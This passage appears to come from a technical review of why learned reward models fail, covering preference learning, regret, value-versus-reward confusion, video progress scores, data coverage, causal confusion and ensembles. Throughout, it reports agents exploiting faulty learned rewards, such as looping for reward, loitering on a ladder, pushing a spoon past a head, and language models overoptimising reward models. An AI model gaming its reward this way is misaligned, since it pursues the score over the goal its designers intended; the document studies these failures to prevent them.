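Some of the harm in Montezuma's Revenge came simply from mistakes in the labels. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the human labels were wrong, and when Ibarz and colleagues added errors at that rate to the program's labels, performance in this game fell considerably. Most of the other games were hardly affected. The networks were also small by current standards and learned from at most a few thousand comparisons, so the size of the effect may be different today. But the incentive in Breakout doesn't depend on the size of the network, because if the reward model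 rewards hitting the ball, a better network will only do so more accurately.

In other games, the annotators' habit of rewarding progress helped. Ibarz and colleagues think this habit was probably why human labels worked better than the program's in Beamrider. The clearest case is the racing game Enduro in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so A3C, a standard learning algorithm, makes little progress even when it trains on the true score. Annotators tended to prefer any clip that showed progress toward passing a car, and agents trained on their choices did better than A3C with the true score. Asking annotators to prefer clips in which a simulated four-legged robot stood upright also helped it learn to move.

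The two groups of games probably differ in whether repeatedly collecting the extra reward helps the agent reach its goal. In Enduro, an agent that keeps catching up with other cars will eventually pass some of them, which is the point of the game. In Breakout, the agent can make an easy hit, drop the ball and start again without ever improving its score.

### When people judge by regret

The Bradley–Terry loss assumes that annotators compare clips by their partial return, the total reward earned within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people seldom judge this way. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step and an agent starts five steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the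 model predicts that annotators will choose each clip half the time, but almost anyone would choose the first.

Regret captures the difference. It measures how much worse a clip leaves the agent than the best possible behaviour would have. If nothing in the task is random and there is no discounting, then

regret = V*(first state) − [partial return + V*(last state)]

Here V*, the value under the best policy, is minus the number of steps remaining. The clip that moves toward the goal has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the clip that moves away has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. In 2022, Knox and colleagues found that regret explained a set of real human preferences better than partial return did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on this finding and uses regret to generate its simulated preferences.

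A clip's regret is the sum of its actions' advantages under the best policy, with the sign reversed, so an annotator who prefers the clip with less regret prefers the one with the larger total advantage. The Bradley–Terry loss trains the network to give each step a number so that the sums over clips best explain the annotators' choices. If people judge by regret, that number is the optimal advantage. The engineers then have a network that estimates advantages, but they believe it estimates rewards.

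If the estimates were exact, the mistake would do no harm, because the optimal advantage is the reward that results from shaping with the ideal potential V*. For any discount factor, the highest possible return is zero, and an agent gets it only by choosing a best action every time.

Loops cause no trouble either. In the task above, a step toward the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step back has an advantage of −2, so going forward and back earns −2, which is also the loop's true reward.

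### Errors that make loops pay

The loss also does not determine the constant added to a learned advantage. Suppose the network adds 1.1 to every step. The reward for a step toward the goal rises from 0 to 1.1, and the reward for a step back rises from −2 to −0.9, so going forward and back earns 0.2. Without discounting, an agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating this loop, while walking the five steps to the goal earns only 5.5. A learned advantage is also inexact, and an error on a single action can have the same effect. If the network adds no constant but rates the step back at +0.1 instead of −2, the loop earns 0.1.

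To deal with the constant, Knox and colleagues keep clips that researchers usually discard because the episode ends before the clip does. They pad these clips with steps on which nothing happens and the reward is zero. A constant c then counts once in a three-step clip that reaches the goal on its first step, but three times in a clip of three ordinary steps. The constant no longer cancels, so the comparisons give evidence about it.

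In tests on 30 small grid worlds, agents that used the learned advantage as a reward performed poorly without these clips. With the clips, the network's highest prediction in each state moved closer to the correct value of zero but did not always reach it.

To study the remaining errors, Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests on 90 grid worlds of at most ten cells. In each test, they compared two ways of using the same learned advantage. One treated it as a reward and found the policy with the highest return. The other greedily took the action with the highest predicted advantage in the current state. The two performed equally well in all but 75 tests.

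Loops accounted for 73 of these 75 tests. If some loop had a positive total advantage, the agent that treated the advantage as a reward never ended the episode. This hurt when the task was to reach a goal but helped when the best policy was to keep going. If every loop had a negative total, the agent always ended the episode, with the opposite effects. In the other two tests, both methods performed close to the best possible.

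Acting greedily, which means always choosing the action with the highest learned advantage, is simpler and avoids this problem. Adding 1.1 to every action's advantage doesn't change which one is highest. The agent also needs no trial-and-error training after the network has learned from the preferences, whereas using the advantage as a reward adds a long search for behavior that the network can already supply.

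Even so, that search can be quick. In 100 grid worlds, a standard algorithm learned faster from an advantage fitted to 100,000 error-free preferences than from the true reward. Knox and colleagues think this may explain why the usual method works as well as it does despite its inaccurate model of how people choose.

Acting greedily requires finding the highest-scoring action, which is difficult when there are very many to choose from. Advantages also depend on how the environment works. If someone moves a wall, the advantages of actions near it may no longer be correct, even though a reward for reaching the goal still is.

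All of these tests used simulated preferences that followed the regret model exactly, so they show what happens if people judge by regret, but not how often people do so. The regret model also assumes that annotators know the best way to do the task. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise between partial return and regret that only requires annotators to understand where the policy they are watching will lead.

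### Means treated as ends

A network can learn the optimal advantage only if it can distinguish a step toward the goal from a step away from it. Ibarz and colleagues' reward model received only the four most recent game images as input, not the agent's actions. A network that scores states alone has to give a state the same score whichever way the agent is going. It may then learn the value of each state instead, which is more dangerous than learning the advantage.

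In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove this for a simple case. Simulated people compare two clips, each a single move from the same starting state, and judge each clip by the reward earned in it plus the value of the state where it ends. The designer fits a reward for each state with the Bradley–Terry loss. With unlimited data, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant, so the agent is rewarded every time it is in a state that people like only because it leads to the goal. With longer clips, the result is a mixture of reward and value.

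A reward learned from human preferences can have local peaks far from the goal if people are wrong about how the environment works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a five-by-five grid with the goal in the top right corner. One simulated person wrongly believes that a robot can leave through one wall and come back in through the opposite one. To this person, the bottom left corner seems two moves from the goal, although it is eight moves away, and the cells beside it seem three moves away. If the fitted reward follows this person's values, the corner scores higher than its neighbours, and a robot that looks only a step or two ahead will stay there. The top left and bottom right corners become local peaks in the same way.

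An agent with correct beliefs can still get trapped short of the goal. Marklund and colleagues show this with three states: a waiting state with a reward of 0, a middle state with a reward of −1 and a goal with a large reward. The agent can stay in the middle state indefinitely. Reaching the goal returns it to the waiting state, which takes a long time to leave. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds one time in 15. The table compares the average reward per step from two plans, with values measured relative to the waiting state.

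| Plan | True reward | Value used as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep returning to the goal | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Stay in the middle state | −1.0 | 16.8 |

The middle state traps the agent because the agent can stay there but cannot stay at the goal. It is not a local peak, since the goal scores higher, at 18.9. A much smaller error would also trap the agent. If the other rewards were correct, staying in the middle state would be the better plan once its score exceeded 1.25, a sixteenth of the reward at the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that any share of value mixed into the reward, however small, leads the agent to the worst possible result if the reward at the goal is large enough and the wait is long enough.

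This proof covers only their three-state example. They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can rarely return to high-reward states but can easily stay in intermediate ones. Many ordinary tasks fit this description, since a robot that finishes a job usually cannot finish it again in the same episode.

Marklund and colleagues' main example from a real experiment is one of Ibarz and colleagues' agents in Montezuma's Revenge, which had to use a ladder on its way to a key but stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In another game, Private Eye, the agent paced left and right below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect. Marklund and colleagues believe the reward model rewarded these agents for being in states from which the real reward seemed close.

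Human foresight probably did not cause this behaviour, though the behaviour fits that explanation. These agents trained on frozen reward models taken from the best of several runs, and Ibarz and colleagues had only one run per game with human labels. The labels therefore almost certainly came from the program, which uses only the reward within each clip. Ibarz and colleagues instead attribute the behaviour to reward models that were imprecise about when a reward occurred. When a 25-step clip ends with a reward, the network may also credit the steps leading up to it.

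Christiano and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their robot tasks, where a program again supplied the labels. Agents trained with 1,400 comparisons did slightly better than agents trained with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. A reward model can reward the means to a goal even when the annotator judges only results.

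Marklund and Van Roy propose learning the reward and the value as separate functions from the same comparisons and training the agent on the reward alone. In the five-by-five grid, this method recovered the same reward from the person with the wrong beliefs as from a person with correct ones. It took about 15,000 comparisons to reach a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because that state's value then cancels out.

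The method also works if people judge by partial return, since the value function can be zero everywhere. It fails if they judge by regret and have wrong beliefs about the environment, because those beliefs then change how they rate every step, not just the last state.

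## Why do rewards learned from images and video misjudge progress?

Comparing clips takes people's time for every new task, but robots record video anyway, so many engineers compute the reward from images. The score may measure how closely the scene resembles the goal, how much time has passed, or how likely the task is to be finished. Engineers can also ask a vision-language model what percentage of the task is complete. All of these scores usually rise as a robot works toward its goal, but each can misjudge progress when the robot makes a mistake and has to correct it.

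### A bad grip on a cup

Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup. A clean attempt takes six seconds: two to move its hand beside the cup, two to grip it and two to lift it. In the attempt below, the robot grips the rim at a bad angle, lets go and tries again, so it needs nine seconds.

The correct score is 1 minus one-sixth of the time a competent robot would still need. The image score measures resemblance to a picture of the robot holding the cup in the air. Its values are invented for illustration. The time score is the elapsed time divided by nine.

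| Time | Situation | Time still needed | Correct score | Image score | Time score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Hand at rest | 6 s | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 s | Open hand beside the cup | 4 s | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 4 s | Fingers closed on the rim at a bad angle | 5 s | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 5 s | Open hand beside the cup again | 4 s | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 7 s | Firm grip | 2 s | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
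| 9 s | Cup in the air | 0 s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correct score falls when the robot takes the bad grip, because the robot now has to undo it, and rises when the robot lets go. The image score rises with the bad grip because a hand on the cup looks like the goal picture. A robot rewarded with the change in the image score therefore gains 0.30 for taking the bad grip and loses 0.30 for letting go.

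The time score rises in both cases, and it would have risen just as much if the robot had let go of a firm grip for no reason.

### Distance to a goal

To measure how closely two images resemble each other, engineers use a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The distance between two embeddings shows how differently the network represents the two images. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduces VIP, a network trained on about 72,000 short clips of people doing everyday tasks. Training adjusts the embeddings so that the distance between a frame's embedding and that of the clip's last frame reflects the number of steps between them. The designer then supplies a picture of the finished task, and the robot's reward at each step is the decrease in distance to that picture.

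Ma and colleagues prove that this distance falls at every step of the best route if it exactly matches the discounted number of steps remaining. An exact match would also solve the cup problem, since the shortest route from a bad grip begins with letting go. But a learned distance is only approximate, and people in everyday videos mostly go straight to their goals, so the network gets few examples of useful backtracking. An exact match may also be impossible, because the distance between two embeddings is the same in both directions, while knocking a cup over takes much less time than standing it up and refilling it.

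The researchers plotted these distances along videos of people and robots and called each rise a "bump". VIP had far fewer bumps than the other image networks they tested. They also used the distances to control a simulated robot in a kitchen. A planner tried many action sequences and chose the one that ended closest to the goal picture. With VIP, success rose from about 30 to 44 per cent as the planner tried more sequences. With the other networks, success often fell, probably because a more thorough search found more local peaks.

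The goal can also be described in a sentence. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and rewards the agent based on how similar the current image is to a description of the task. According to *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), this method can use a second, baseline description to remove parts of the embedding that are irrelevant to the goal. This may reduce the background's effect on the score, but it provides no information about when the agent needs to retreat.

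CLIP's training on single images also leaves out the order of events. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) therefore combined CLIP's training with VIP's training on video, so that the distance to a text or image goal should fall steadily when someone makes direct progress. But in a later test on videos of unfamiliar robots from many laboratories, LIV's scores for text goals were no better than random.

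### Elapsed time

A simple way to label a video of a successful demonstration with T frames is to give frame t the score t/T. If the demonstrator goes straight to the goal, this label is correct, because the remaining work shrinks at the same rate as the remaining time. In a clean six-second attempt at lifting the cup, t/T gives 0.33 when the hand is beside the cup and 0.67 when the grip is firm, which are the correct scores.

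Such labels take almost no work to make, so they suit very large collections of video. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used 24 sources of robot, human and simulated video, with no frames scored by hand. The researchers took eleven evenly spaced frames from each episode and labelled them 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0. The trained model then scored a robot's own recorded attempts, and the researchers retrained the robot mainly on the high-scoring ones. The robot's success rate rose on all four real tasks, by 12 to 80 percentage points. When the original vision-language model did the scoring without this training, the robot got worse at two of the four tasks.

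*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 4,000 hours of video. Its model, VLAC, compares two frames and estimates how much of the remaining task the robot completed between them. For frames i and i + Δt, the label is Δt/(T − i). With VLAC's output as the reward, the success rate on four real tasks rose from about 30 to about 90 per cent within 200 attempts.

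Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that time can pass without progress, for example when the robot stands still. If fewer than 1 per cent of the pixels change between two frames, they set the label to zero. This deals with idle robots, but it may also assign zero to small movements that matter, such as lining up the fingers with a handle.

### What successful demonstrations leave out

In clean demonstrations, time and progress always rise together. A network that learns how a robot lifts a cup might fit the labels no better than one that only estimates how long the robot has been moving, so training doesn't favor the first. Michaud and colleagues' reward model had the same weakness, because it learned a wrong rule that agreed with the true reward on every scene like those in training.

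If the demonstrator makes a mistake, the labels themselves are wrong. In the nine-second attempt, the time label for the bad grip is 0.44, while the correct score is 0.17. A network that receives the whole video so far can reproduce the wrong labels by keeping track of time, but a network that receives one image at a time has to give the same score at two seconds and at five, because the images look the same. The labels at those two moments are 0.22 and 0.56, and the score with the smallest squared error is their average, 0.39.

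Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, describe this averaging as a general problem in long tasks whose stages look alike. If an image could come from early or late in the task, the average falls in the middle and is wrong either way. Their model predicts a probability for each level of progress, then selects the likely level nearest its previous estimate.

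### Why reversed video is a poor substitute for mistakes

Successful demonstrations contain few setbacks, so engineers often create artificial ones by playing video backwards and labelling it with falling scores. Zhai and colleagues, for instance, train VLAC on pairs of frames in both orders. Reversing the video prevents the network from succeeding merely by counting frames, since the count still rises while the label falls.

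But Wang and colleagues point out that a reversed video can show physically impossible events and may not resemble a real mistake. A video of the robot lifting a cup, played backwards, shows the hand gently lowering the cup to the table and letting go. When a robot drops a cup, the hand stays in the air while the cup falls, and a network trained on the reversed video has no example of this.

Reversed video can also teach the network to penalize a correct retreat. A clean approach played backwards shows an open hand moving away from the cup while the progress label falls. A robot backing away from a bad grip looks almost the same, so the network may learn to lower its score too.

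Wang and colleagues therefore collected 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles, and marked real mistakes such as empty grasps and dropped objects. Even here, mistakes took up only about 1.3 per cent of the frames. During each mistake, the training label for progress falls no faster than it was rising beforehand. This limit is a convention and can understate the loss, since a dropped bottle can instantly undo several seconds of work.

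### The probability of success

A success classifier estimates the probability that the robot has finished the task, which VLAC can also do. To train VLAC for this, Zhai and colleagues label frames in the first 80 per cent of a demonstration as unfinished and those in the last 5 per cent as finished. They leave out the frames in between because the exact moment of completion is hard to determine.

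A network that learns these labels perfectly outputs zero for most of the attempt. In the cup example, it would correctly give the resting hand, the bad grip and the firm grip the same score of zero. Zhai and colleagues note that rewards from such classifiers usually appear only when the task is nearly complete.

Small probabilities can still contain useful information. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is barely visible on a scale from 0 to 1, but on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 0.01 to 1. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses this information without training a reward model. It gives a vision-language model the video so far and a statement that the video shows a robot completing the task, then asks whether the statement is true. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model answers "True". On successful attempts, this score generally rises while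 the robot is working and levels off between subtasks.

The wording of the question affects how well the method works. Chen and colleagues also tried scoring each video by how likely the model was to produce the instruction itself, which worked less well. They suspect that if the instruction is to peel an apple, the word "apple" becomes likely as soon as an apple is in view, even if the robot hasn't peeled it.

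To compare scores within one video, Chen and colleagues rescale them so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Even an attempt that never gets near the cup therefore scores 1 at its highest-scoring moment. The rescaling also needs the whole video, so a robot can't use it during an attempt. Chen and colleagues use it only for evaluation and plotting.

### Asking for a percentage

A vision-language model can also estimate directly what percentage of a task is complete. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, found that models given the frames in order tend to return steadily rising percentages for every video, however badly the robot does. They suspect that the models learned to rely on frame order when they were trained to describe videos.

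Their remedy, called GVL, shuffles the frames before asking the model for the percentages. It also gives the model the first frame as a reference point, because many videos would make equal sense played backwards. The prompt, which *ROVER* (2025) reproduces, also states that the robot's skill is unknown and requests a negative percentage for any frame that shows less progress than the first.

To test GVL, the researchers introduced value-order correlation (VOC), which measures how well the ranking of the scores matches the order of the frames. It is 1 if the scores rise at every step and −1 if they fall at every step. On one large set of robot demonstrations, GVL's VOC averaged 0.74, compared with −0.08 when the model scored each frame separately. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, the median was 0.12, and it rose to 0.37 when the model also received one worked example.

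Without shuffling, VOC was high for both successful and failed attempts, so it did not distinguish them. A high VOC is therefore a good sign on a clean success but a bad one on a failed attempt. GVL's scores are more informative but noisier. The method also needs frames from the whole video, so it works better on finished recordings than on a robot that is still acting.

The model can also write out the remaining steps before it estimates progress. Liang and colleagues note that the score can then rise during a necessary retreat if the written steps include it. If the steps are wrong, the score can rise smoothly while the robot does the wrong task.

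### What the camera does not show

None of these methods can score what the camera does not show. If the camera is overhead, the robot's hand may hide the cup as the fingers close, so a firm grip and an empty hand look the same. Ma and colleagues found an average VOC of −0.01 for GVL on DROID, a large set of household robot recordings. In many of the low-scoring videos, the camera missed the robot's movements or something blocked its view of the arm or the objects.

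A poor camera view can also make a robot perform worse. In a test on seven real tasks, Ma and colleagues gave more weight in training to the moments when GVL's score rose. The robot improved on four tasks and did equally well on one. It did worse at opening a drawer and removing gears, because the view from above did not show enough detail. Successes out of ten attempts fell from 6 to 4 for the drawer and from 7 to 4.67 for the gears, where partly completed attempts counted as fractions.

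The other methods have similar limits. VIP's rewards agreed closely with hand-written ones on only eight of twelve simulated tasks, even when close agreement from one of three camera positions was enough to count. Chen and colleagues warn that their method's scores may be noisy when a task depends on precise alignment or small objects.

Because the final scene may be hidden from view, Wu and colleagues average the three highest scores from an attempt instead of using the last one, but this means a robot that lifts a cup and then drops it can keep its high score. Ideally, a reward model would flag when the images show too little to judge progress, but none of the 27 systems that Liang and colleagues tested on their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, did so.

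### Learning from retries

Human demonstrators make mistakes too, and they usually correct them. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) use these corrections in *Beyond Monotonic Progress* to train a reward model called ReTVL. For each mistake, a person marks only the moment when the correction begins, called the retry keypoint. In the cup example, this is at four seconds, when the fingers start to open.

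The score should be lowest around this moment. Qin and colleagues sample the video at five frames per second and train the network on pairs of frames. Frames from 2.4 to 0.4 seconds before the keypoint should score higher than those within 0.2 seconds of it, and so should frames from 0.4 to 2.4 seconds after it. On either side, a frame farther from the keypoint should score higher than a nearer one. If V₊ is the score that should be higher and V₋ the score that should be lower, the loss is

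loss = −w log σ((V₊ − V₋) / 0.1), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to the scores of two moments instead of the totals of two clips. If V₊ is 0.50 and V₋ is 0.45, the loss before weighting is 0.47. If the two scores are swapped, it is 0.97. The weight w shrinks as the higher-scoring frame gets farther from the keypoint, because a distant frame is less certain to belong to the mistake or its correction. At a distance of 1.2 seconds, w is about 0.37.

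ReTVL still trains on the time label t/T away from the keypoints in successful demonstrations, and on a score of 0 for the last frame of a failed one. It uses these easily obtained labels where they are likely to be right.

The extra labels don't take long to add, either. Qin and colleagues trained ReTVL on 30 demonstrations for each of four real-robot tasks, and marking the retries took about 43 seconds per demonstration. Three annotators placed the keypoints within 0.19 seconds of each other on average. Their average differences were larger for when a mistake began (0.51 seconds) and when the recovery was complete (0.66 seconds).

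The researchers then tested four reward models on 20 new demonstrations per task. One, RECAP-Value, is a progress baseline that learns how many steps remain until success. The table gives VOC on clean successes. It also gives the share of retries in which the average score in the second before or the second after the keypoint was higher than the score at the keypoint. The first row gives the results for a score that simply rises with time.

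| Reward model | VOC | Higher before the retry | Higher after the retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time alone | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 0.329 | 0.917 |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 0.086 | 0.828 |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 0.296 | 0.854 |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 0.740 | 0.967 |

Robometer had the highest VOC of the four models but was the worst at detecting mistakes. It scored the state before the mistake higher than the retry state in only 8.6% of cases, compared with 74.0% for ReTVL. Robometer's training includes reversed video, and its score drops when a robot lets something fall, but it is evidently not sensitive to a slightly misplaced grip. The comparison favours ReTVL because the test measures the same dip in score that ReTVL is trained to produce.

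The policies that Qin and colleagues trained give more independent evidence. Plain behaviour cloning trains a robot to copy all demonstrations equally, including the mistakes. Of the other two versions, one gave more weight to parts of the demonstrations where RECAP-Value's score rose, and the other did the same with ReTVL's score. The table shows each version's success rate over 20 trials per task.

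| Task | Plain cloning | Weighted by RECAP-Value | Weighted by ReTVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60 | 65 | 85 |
| Stack three blocks | 45 | 80 | 95 |
| Fold a towel | 50 | 65 | 80 |
| Put an object in a drawer | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Mean | 41 | 63 | 80 |

Each trial counts for five percentage points, so differences on a single task are uncertain, but the methods rank in the same order on all four tasks. RECAP-Value alone accounts for more than half of the total gain, so an imperfect progress score can still be very useful for choosing what to copy. The rest of the gain probably comes from better detection of mistakes. On separate test demonstrations, RECAP-Value gave harmful actions an average weight of 0.54 and ReTVL gave them 0.11, compared with 1 in plain cloning.

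How the network learns about the dip also matters. When Qin and colleagues replaced the paired comparisons with time labels lowered by hand around each retry, VOC rose to 0.994, but the share of retries with a higher score beforehand fell from 0.740 to 0.486. They suspect that the network memorised the pattern of numbers without learning what a mistake looks like. Wang and colleagues also use lowered labels, but with many more recorded mistakes. The extra data might make up for the weaker training signal, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same tasks.

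ReTVL covers only mistakes that the demonstrator corrects. Qin and colleagues left out failed corrections, long detours such as picking up the wrong object, and objects that fell out of reach. They have also used the scores only to weight existing demonstrations, so it is unclear how well ReTVL would work as a reward for a robot learning by trial and error.

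## What happens where the reward model has seen too little data?

A reward model can be wrong about a situation because its training data contained nothing similar. Coverage is how well the data include the situations an agent will meet when it trains on the model. Where coverage is poor, the model still outputs a reward, but the data don't determine its value.

Learning from preferences tends to cover situations unevenly. In Christiano and colleagues' method, the agent and the reward model train together, and annotators compare clips of the agent's recent behaviour. If a robot is learning to stand up, most clips at first show it on the floor. Once it has learned, it gets up within a second and stands for the rest of the episode, so nearly all new clips show it standing. The reward model may become very accurate about standing while its scores for getting up are arbitrary. The trained robot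 no longer needs those scores, but a new robot that starts on the floor does, and the scores may have dips and local peaks between lying down and standing.

### Better first agents, worse new agents

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in HalfCheetah, a simulated task that rewards a robot for running forward and penalizes effort. A program with access to the true reward compared pairs of 50-step clips. Each reward model received 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the first agent trained between rounds, for totals of 1 million to 8 million steps. They then froze each reward model and trained five new agents on it from scratch, which is called relearning. They trained ten reward models at each setting.

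With more training, the first agents improved, but the new agents got worse. Every run used the same number of comparisons, so a lack of labels can't explain the decline. In a sample data set from an 8-million-step run, almost all the clips showed fast running, while the clips from a 1-million-step run covered the whole range from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the longer runs left too few comparisons showing how poor running turns into good running, which is the guidance an untrained agent needs.

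The effect did not appear in a ten-by-ten grid world where the agent had to reach a corner. The researchers suggest that in such a simple world, the first agent either finds the best policy in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails completely. Their method may also have hidden the effect, because in the grid worlds they calculated each new agent's policy directly from the learned reward instead of training the agent by trial and error. This calculation can find a path through a dip in the learned reward that would stop an agent learning by trial and error. The test could therefore reveal a learned reward that led to the wrong destination, but not one that guided the agent poorly along the way.

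### An unvisited room

In another of McKinney and colleagues' grid worlds, the learned reward did point to the wrong place. A wall with a gap two cells wide divides a 20-by-20 grid into two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The first agents mostly stayed there, so the reward models got few clips from the outer room. Reward models made of a single network gave some cells in the outer room falsely high rewards. One outer cell that scores higher than every cell in the inner room is enough to make an agent loiter in it. Some new agents did much better than the first agents, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

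The researchers then trained five networks and used their average score as the reward. With this ensemble, every new agent did at least as well as the first agent. Averaging works here because the networks make different mistakes. Suppose the best inner cell scores 10, and the five networks give an outer cell scores of 12, 0, 2, −1 and 3. An agent rewarded by the first network alone would go to the outer cell, but the outer cell's average score is only 3.2. The ensemble made almost no difference to the first agents, so a designer who tested only those would have missed its benefit.

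### Why continued labelling helps

In a similar test, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their Atari experiments and trained a new agent on each for 50 million steps. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had trained alongside a changing reward model, even though a fixed one should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where their predicted return rose dramatically while their game score collapsed.

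Ibarz and colleagues found that these failures persisted only when the reward model was frozen. They explain that when labelling continues, clips of an agent exploiting a fault in the reward soon fill the recent data. The annotator marks those clips down, and the next update to the reward model removes the fault. Even when the reward model was still being updated, the predicted reward sometimes rose while the score fell, especially with noisy labels, but the score recovered. The labels covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience.

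Wolf and Kirk (2025) found a similar benefit for language models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, they retrained reward models over several rounds with new feedback. The language models exploited errors in the reward less with each round, but the improvement got smaller each time.

Continued labelling is much more likely to correct a score that is too high than one that is too low, because the agent seeks out high-scoring states and so produces new clips of them. If a state on the only route to the goal scores far below its neighbours, the agent learns to avoid it, no new clips show it, and its score stays too low. Demonstrations can supply the missing data by showing the whole route. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye from preferences alone but did much better with demonstrations. These games are also hard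 to explore, so the result does not show that mistakenly low scores were the cause.

### Causal confusion

Data can cover many states and still leave out the cases that would distinguish the right rule from a wrong one. The reward model may then rely on a feature that only happens to accompany the true reward, an error known as causal confusion. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this error in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm must bring its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on their arm.

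The researchers recorded 324 attempts at each task, ranging from expert to random behaviour, and a program used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs. They then trained some agents on the resulting reward model and others on the true reward. The table shows the reward model's accuracy on pairs of new attempts, the return it predicted for each group of agents, and how often each group succeeded.

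| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Predicted return, agents trained on the reward model | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Predicted return, agents trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| Success, agents trained on the reward model | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success, agents trained on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |

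The agents trained on the reward model failed because the learned reward was wrong, not because they had trained too little. They earned more predicted reward than the successful agents did. In the feeding task, let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth in centimetres, negative in front of the face. The correct reward is −|d|, which is highest when the spoon is at the mouth, but the network learned to reward d.

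| Position of the spoon | Correct rule, −\|d\| | Learned rule, d |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind the mouth | −10 | +10 |

The two rules agree whenever the spoon approaches from the front and stops at the mouth, as it did in most of the recorded attempts. The learned reward therefore rises up to the goal and beyond it, so the robot moves the spoon past the person's head.

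In Reacher, high joint speeds were correlated with slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. Performance improved greatly when the researchers removed the joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the spoon's position, which the network misused, is relevant.

More data of the same kind helped more in some tasks than in others. When Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326, the success rate rose from 5.7 to 60.3 per cent in the feeding task but only from 4 to 10 per cent in Reacher. They also tried continued labelling, adding ten new attempts by the latest agent in each of 50 rounds. The agent still behaved poorly, even though the reward model's accuracy remained high. They call this test preliminary, and it is unclear why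 continued labelling worked in Atari but not here.

One of their results may show a reward model that favoured the right behaviour but guided agents towards it poorly. In HalfCheetah, the reward model trained on the most data gave a return of 816 to agents trained on the true reward and 191 to agents trained on its own scores. This ranking was correct, as the first group succeeded 86 per cent of the time and the second only 33 per cent. Tien and colleagues attribute the second group's poor performance to the training algorithm and expect better settings and longer training to help. But dips or plateaus in the learned reward could also explain it, and the experiment does not rule them out.

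Michaud and colleagues found that a wrong rule did little harm in Seaquest, as in their grid world. Their reward model relied on the score display, and its predictions became much noisier when they removed the display. But an agent trained on those noisy predictions still played about as well as one trained on the true reward.

### When an ensemble helps

An ensemble removes errors that its members make independently, but not errors that they share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error of J models as

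σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

Here σ² is the error variance of a single model, and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. With five models and no correlation, the variance falls to 0.2σ². With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.6σ², and even 100 models would leave 0.505σ².

In the two-room grid, the data contained little information about the outer room, so each network's scores there depended largely on its random starting weights, and the networks made different errors. In the feeding task, the data favour the wrong rule, so five networks trained on them would probably all learn it, and averaging their scores would still send the spoon behind the person's head.

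Afrin and Shihab also prove that the models' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Disagreement therefore cannot warn of every error, because the models agree on the ones they share. Ibarz and colleagues found that using ensemble disagreement to choose which clips to label worked no better than choosing them at random.

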